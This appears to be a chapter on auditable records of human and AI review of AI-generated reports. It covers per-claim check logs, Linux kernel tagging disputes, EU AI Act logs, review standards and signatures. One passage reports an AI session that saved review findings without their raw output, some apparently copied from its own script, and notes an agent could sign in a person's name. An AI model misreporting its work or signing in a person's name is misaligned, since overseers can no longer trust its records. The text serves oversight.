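After a person or an AI check approves an output, someone may need to know what the approval covered. A customer may dispute a figure, a regulator may ask who checked it, or the company may find a fault in one of its checkers. A file marked "reviewed" is little help. The lawyer in *Noland* could honestly have marked his briefs "reviewed" because he had run them through AI tools, even though they contained fabricated quotations. A colleague who had compared a brief line by line with the original judgments could have used the same word.

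"Human in the loop" is no more precise, because it can describe an analyst who spends forty minutes with a supplier's accounts or a manager who clicks "approve" after ten seconds. A reader can't tell from either phrase which claims someone checked, what evidence they used or what they left unresolved.

Scientists' statements about their use of AI have the same weakness. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) notes that these statements are mostly self-attested and use broad categories such as grammar support, so nobody can verify them. The paper proposes an "inspection card" for each use of a model. Its sample card covers a literature review drafted with a small Llama model, and lists the model's settings and a 64-character code that identifies the input files. Only one sentence covers the human check, stating that the authors verified all interpretations, claims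 and references. A reader could reuse the model's settings but could not tell which author opened which reference.

### Nine fields for each claim

A usable record has a separate entry for each claim, because one report can contain claims that need different checks. Each entry has nine fields:

1. the claim, in the report's own words
2. the exact version of the report, and the model that wrote it
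3. the checker, which is a named person, or a model or program with its version
4. what the checker saw
5. the method
6. the verdict: verified, rejected or unresolved
7. any objection, and what happened to it
8. the time spent
9. who accepted the result, and when

The table shows these for three claims from the invented report on Harlow Castings. A model checked the first claim, a program checked the second, and a person checked the third.

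| Field | Deliveries | Revenue | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Late deliveries fell to 2%" | "Revenue of £48 million in 2025" | "An outside auditor passed both of them in March 2026" |
| Version | Draft 3, by Claude Opus 5.5 | Draft 3, by Claude Opus 5.5 | Draft 3, by Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Checker | GPT-5.6 Sol, with the version named in the provider's reply | Accounts script, version 1.4 | Maya Lind, buyer |
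| What it saw | The claim and pages 8–9 of Harlow's annual review | The claim and the revenue field in Harlow's filed accounts | The whole report and the auditor's register |
| Method | Compared the claim with the passage, once, in a fresh context | Compared the two figures to the nearest million | Searched the register, then phoned the auditor |
| Verdict | Rejected | Verified | Unresolved |
| Objection and outcome | 2% is the share of goods that customers returned. Lind confirmed this and corrected draft 4 | None | The register lists one foundry, and the auditor has not replied about the other. Lind marked the claim as unconfirmed in draft 4 |
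| Time | 20 seconds | Under 1 second | 25 minutes |
| Accepted by | Tom Reyes, purchasing manager, 2 December 2026 | Tom Reyes, 2 December 2026 | Tom Reyes, 2 December 2026 |

Reyes can see from this that nobody has confirmed the second foundry's audit, and can decide whether to wait for the auditor before signing. If all three claims had been listed under the heading "reviewed", they would have looked equally safe.

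The corrected sentence about returned goods needs its own entry because it is a new claim, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked a different sentence. The revenue entry can carry over to draft 4 if the sentence and its source are unchanged, which software can confirm.

Recording what the checker saw matters most when the checker is a model. In the purchasing case, if the record had said "the report only" next to the claim about the safety audit, the manager would have had a good reason to distrust the approval. The second and third fields together also show whether the same model wrote and checked a claim, or whether the two models came from the same family.

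The record has to include every attempt. If it contains only the last one, four rejections followed by an approval look the same as one approval.

Good records also make a checker's mistakes easier to correct. If the company learns that one version of its checker often confuses late deliveries with returns, it can use them to find the delivery claims that version passed and recheck only those.

Keeping such records takes time, but software can fill in most of the fields. In the earlier example of 10,000 reports a month, people spent 115 hours reviewing the 1,375 that the AI check flagged. Writing notes for one minute on each of those would add 23 hours, an increase of a fifth. Doing the same for all 10,000 reports would take 167 hours, more than the reviews took.

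### A failed check recorded as a clean one

Song's comparison of AI reviewers, described earlier, shows how incomplete records can distort results. Song audited the records of all 900 review sessions against the raw files and found that 14 calls to outside models had failed. Five had timed out or crashed, and nine had returned output the program could not read. The program had scored all 14 as reviews that found no errors.

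Eight of the failures came from one arrangement with 90 sessions, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the work without seeing the original request. If the successful sessions averaged 27%, counting the eight failures as zero would lower the average to about 24.6%. Song was looking for differences of two or three points in these scores, and acknowledges that the pattern depends on how one scores the failures.

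In a company, the same mistake would let unchecked reports go out as well as distort an average. If the program sends a report whenever the checker raises no objection, it will do so even when the check times out. The program should record a failed call as unresolved and either rerun the check or send the report to a person for review.

Song also had trouble tracing the origin of some records. For the 360 sessions in which Claude reviewed its own work, the AI session running the experiment had copied the findings into files without keeping the raw output. In several runs, all 30 files had the same timestamp. In one run, 92% of the descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song could not confirm that the descriptions were unedited review output, and excluded the run. Song describes the remaining records of this kind as "unverified rather than known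 to be clean".

The records for the outside reviewers named the model that Song had requested but not the version that the provider ran. A company can avoid most of these problems by having its software save the complete reply from each call, with any version identifier it contains, before another program summarises it.

### What a reviewer's tag asserts

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have long used short lines of text called tags to record who did what to each change. With "Signed-off-by", a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. "Reviewed-by" concerns the quality of the change.

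At first, the "Reviewed-by" tag had no agreed meaning. The kernel developer Jonathan Corbet pointed out that it had therefore added little value, and proposed a written statement to go with it (Corbet (2007), *RFC: reviewer's statement of oversight*). Under the present rules, people who offer the tag state that they have done a technical review, sent any concerns to the submitter and received a satisfactory response. They also state that they know of no problem serious enough to keep the change out, but they do not guarantee that the code works.

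In May 2026 an AI bot added a "Reviewed-by" tag to a change. The developer Krzysztof Kozlowski objected in the thread *Re: Stop false review statements* that a bot cannot make the reviewer's statement. Another developer asked where the rules forbade it. Kozlowski then proposed new wording in the patch *Clarify that "reviewer" is a person*, arguing that tools can neither make statements nor take responsibility for a review. The dispute was about what the tag means, not whether AI can find bugs. A project can record an AI's findings under a different tag, so readers know that no person made the reviewer's statement.

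The Linux kernel document *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add "Signed-off-by" tags. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI wrote, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. If an assistant could not build or test a fix, or could not reproduce the bug, the submission must disclose this, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

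### Whether to name the model

The kernel's developers also argued for much of 2026 about how to record the use of AI. Their rules originally called for contributors to name the AI tool and model version in an "Assisted-by" tag. On 1 July, the patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026) proposed replacing these names with "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that the names gave AI companies free advertising and developers little or no useful information.

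In a reply, Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons for asking for the models' names. Developers could find the changes a model had helped to write if it turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw, or if a court ruling on copyright went against it. Corbet did not know whether either use would matter in practice.

The maintainers adopted Brauner's wording, which was in Linux kernel documentation by September. In October the developer Sasha Levin proposed removing the tag. On 15 October, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported that the requirement had gone. A day later, *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (Linuxiac, 2026) described the removal as widely supported but not yet merged. By early November the section on "Assisted-by" had disappeared from the documentation.

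Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, according to an LWN article quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). The suggested place to explain this is the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches. Mailing-list archives keep these emails, but their text does not normally become part of the permanent description of each change.

The main argument for removal was that too few people used the tag. About 10% of the 18,533 changes in release candidates for Linux 7.3 had one, according to Linuxiac, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it, so maintainers couldn't infer anything from a missing tag. Corbet noted in July that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches. A developer replying to Brauner's proposal also pointed out that no one could prove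 a contributor had used AI and concealed it.

Developers also disagreed about what the tag should cover. In the thread on removing it, one participant contrasted a patch that a model wrote from a single request with one that a person had carefully reviewed, though both would carry "Assisted-by: LLM". Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing what the model had done, such as design, code or tests, which would give reviewers more information.

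Defenders of the tag replied that low compliance was a reason to enforce the rule. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, took this view in a July exchange quoted in Stoakes (2026), *Re: Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. By October he supported removing the requirement. Others valued a standard tag because it is much easier to search for than free text in an email. LPAR objects that without the tag, nobody can easily tell whether AI-written code introduced a defect.

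Naming the model in each tag makes it easier to find that model's errors later. Suppose one model helped with a fifth of the roughly 1,850 tagged changes for Linux 7.3, and developers later discover that it tends to make a particular memory error. With model names, they could start with about 370 changes. With only "LLM" in the tags, they would have to search all 1,850, and with no tags, all 18,533. But even with model names, they would still miss every change whose author had left out the tag, and those probably outnumbered the tagged ones.

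Removing the tag was therefore reasonable for a project whose contributors choose their own tools and report their own use of them. The same argument does not apply to a company that runs its own checks, because its software can automatically save the name and version of every model. If the company records only "LLM" for both the writer and the checker, it cannot trace an error to a particular model or tell whether a model approved its own work. In the same thread, Chehab (2026) quotes a smaller objection from Theodore Tso, that some developers use unreleased models whose names are secret. An internal record can use code names for these models, as long as someone keeps a list of which model each name refers to.

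### Logs for face matches and evidence reviews

European law will require some organisations to record who verified an AI's result. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, it also sets out a minimum log:

- when each use began and ended
- the database against which the system compared the input
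- the input that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item refers to the two people who must separately confirm a match under Article 14. Organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The rules apply from 2 December 2027, after the postponement described earlier.

A log like this would let an investigator find and question the people who confirmed a wrong match. But Article 12 does not require it to record what they looked at, how long each of them took or whether either had doubts. An organisation that wants to know whether they compared carefully or just clicked to confirm has to log more than this minimum.

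Research guidelines ask for more detail about the method. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *ARISMA*, propose a standard for systematic reviews, which collect and assess the published evidence on a question. AI can have a large effect on such a review without readers noticing, because the finished review shows them only the studies that were kept. In one opioid policy review they cite, GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles, which left people to assess the remaining 4%. They also cite a survey in which only about 5% of reviews explicitly reported using machine learning.

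ARISMA requires researchers to add an appendix on AI methods to the plan they write before the review. The appendix covers the task, the tool and its version, how the researchers access it, the form of the prompt and the type of input. It also covers how they will validate the tool, what people must oversee, when to stop using it, how it might fail and how they will report all this. The researchers must date and justify any changes they make to these methods during the review.

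How much checking a task needs depends on what the AI does. Suggesting search terms or removing duplicates is "assistive" and the easiest to justify. Deciding whether a study qualifies is "adjudicative", and researchers must first test the model against human decisions. Drafting text is "generative", and the draft never counts as evidence in itself. The purchasing company would therefore keep a fuller record when a model approves a claim than when it only finds the page to read.

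Moghaddam and Alipour revised ARISMA after interviews with 21 researchers and information specialists, whose concerns included logging prompts and model versions. The interviews helped make the standard clearer and more complete, but they did not test whether reviews that follow it contain fewer errors. The appendix describes a planned method, so a company that borrows it still needs to record what happened to each claim.

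### Recording who changed what

A record of checks does not show who made the decisions that shaped a report. Eigner and colleagues' framework, which includes the fidelity audit, also has a dialog report that reconstructs those decisions from the conversation between a person and an AI. The dialog report numbers every turn that has content and quotes the person word for word, so readers can compare it with the conversation.

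The main part is a "correction ledger", which counts the turns in which the person corrected the AI and those in which the AI corrected the person. A correction is a change to the other's next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for accepting a result. Changes of language or format are counted separately. If Reyes tells the model to use Harlow's own accounts instead of its parent company's, that is one correction by a person. If Reyes narrows the claim after a warning from the model that the accounts cover only nine months, that is one correction by the AI.

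For each turning point, the dialog report quotes the decisive words and describes what the person and the AI each contributed and what the AI could have done better. It gives no overall percentage of AI work because a correction of one concept can't sensibly be added to thousands of lines of generated code. When it is unclear whether a turn counts, the report gives the total with and without it, and the person confirms how to classify it.

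A dialog report can expose problems that no check of the finished work would find, such as an AI running experiments before anyone had agreed on their design. But the number of corrections a person made is a poor measure of care, because someone who made none may have read everything and agreed, or may have read nothing. Eigner and colleagues did not produce a dialog report for their small trial, so the effort it takes and its reliability are still unknown.

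Their claim-checking tools follow two other rules worth copying. They keep a record of every call, including the failed ones. A verdict's wording must also match the evidence, so a report may use "proved" only for a general proof or an exact certificate, and must use "checked on examples" if the tool tried particular cases. In the supplier record, "matches the filed accounts" would likewise be better than "true".

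### A named tutor

A university course shows what a named human verifier can add and how hard that contribution is to measure. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied a compulsory first-year economics course whose two halves, microeconomics and macroeconomics, were tested in one exam. In 2024/25 the lecturer used Google's NotebookLM, which generates material from uploaded documents, to make podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides for the second half.

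A named graduate teaching assistant checked everything before release. The teaching assistant compared definitions with the slides and checked that diagrams used the course's terms, that examples suited the level, and that the documents supported each quiz answer. Where the material was vague or did not fit the course, the teaching assistant changed the prompts or regenerated the section. Students received the material labeled "AI-generated and academically verified".

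The first half of the course had no such material, and neither half had any the year before. Each year had 85 students, with no overlap. Dang and Nguyen estimated the effect by comparing the changes in the two halves:

effect = (change in second-half marks) − (change in first-half marks)

The average gain was 2.34 marks out of 50. The share of second-half marks below 60%, an important boundary for British degrees, was 24.7 percentage points lower than the comparison predicted, which is about 21 students in a class of 85. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the lowest-scoring fifth. When the researchers removed the lowest marks from the earlier class, the effect at the 60% boundary held up but the average gain did not.

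The experiment cannot show that the tutor's checking caused the improvement, because no group received the same material unchecked or extra material written by a person. Dang and Nguyen accept that additional material alone could have helped weaker students most. Students may also have moved revision time from the first half to the second. The experiment had only one earlier class for comparison, so it cannot show whether the two halves would otherwise have followed the same trend.

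The case for naming the verifier therefore rests mainly on argument. Dang and Nguyen point out that checking an explanation takes knowledge, time and confidence, which weaker students have least of. A tutor who checks it first does that work for everyone. Naming the verifier also gives students a reason to trust the material besides its fluent wording, and tells them who is responsible for its accuracy. Notes from informal interviews and feedback with 36 students suggest that the label encouraged them to use the material and that they still checked it themselves.

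Dang and Nguyen also call verification labour and observe that universities' workload models tend to leave it out. The tutor's time is worth logging, since otherwise the material would seem to have taken almost no work. The tutor's changes are worth logging too, because the first drafts were "usable but not releasable" and a list of corrections would show what the check achieved and which kinds of error to look for next time. The label alone is nearly as vague as "reviewed", because students cannot learn from it what the tutor compared or changed.

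### What signatures and hashes prove

Hashes and digital signatures can make part of a record hard to falsify. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Binkyte and colleagues' inspection card uses SHA-256, a type of hash that is always 64 characters long. Changing £48 million to £84 million in a report would give a completely different code. To sign a file digitally, a person's software combines the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

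| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | This is the same file that the record refers to | The file's contents are true |
| Digital signature | Someone with this person's secret key signed this file | The person did it themselves, or opened the file |
| Timestamp from an independent service | The file existed by this time | Anyone had read it by then |

For the Harlow report, these would show whether Reyes accepted draft 3 or draft 4, but not whether Reyes looked at the entry on the second foundry. An AI agent with access to Reyes's computer might be able to sign in Reyes's name, so the key should be kept where the agent cannot use it. The kernel's "Signed-off-by" offers less protection because it is ordinary text that anyone can type. The ban on AI agents adding it works only if people and their tools follow it.

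Hashes can also protect confidential records. Binkyte and colleagues removed conversation logs from their public files to stay anonymous to peer reviewers, and published the hashes instead. If they later release the logs, readers can confirm that nobody has altered them since. Short entries, however, can be guessed from their hashes. If a hidden verdict can only be "approved" or "rejected", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the entry before hashing it prevents this, as long as the string stays secret until the entry is released.

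A hash can show that a file has not changed since it was hashed, but not that its contents are true. If Song had hashed the doubtful files as soon as the script created them, the hashes would have matched at the audit, but it would still have been unclear whether a model had produced the findings. The software has to save the original output first and calculate the hash from that.

A signature cannot show that a person read something, but other entries in the record can provide evidence of whether they did. A reviewer who approved a twelve-page report after ten seconds almost certainly didn't read it, while one who had it open for half an hour may have read it or may have been doing something else. A detail found only in the source, such as the number on the auditor's certificate, is better evidence if the reviewer has to enter it, though a model with access to the register could supply it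 too. A company can also put an occasional planted error in a reviewer's queue, record whether the reviewer catches it, and remove it before anyone uses the report. If Lind signed off on an invented audit that the register does not list, her signature would show only that she had failed to check that file.
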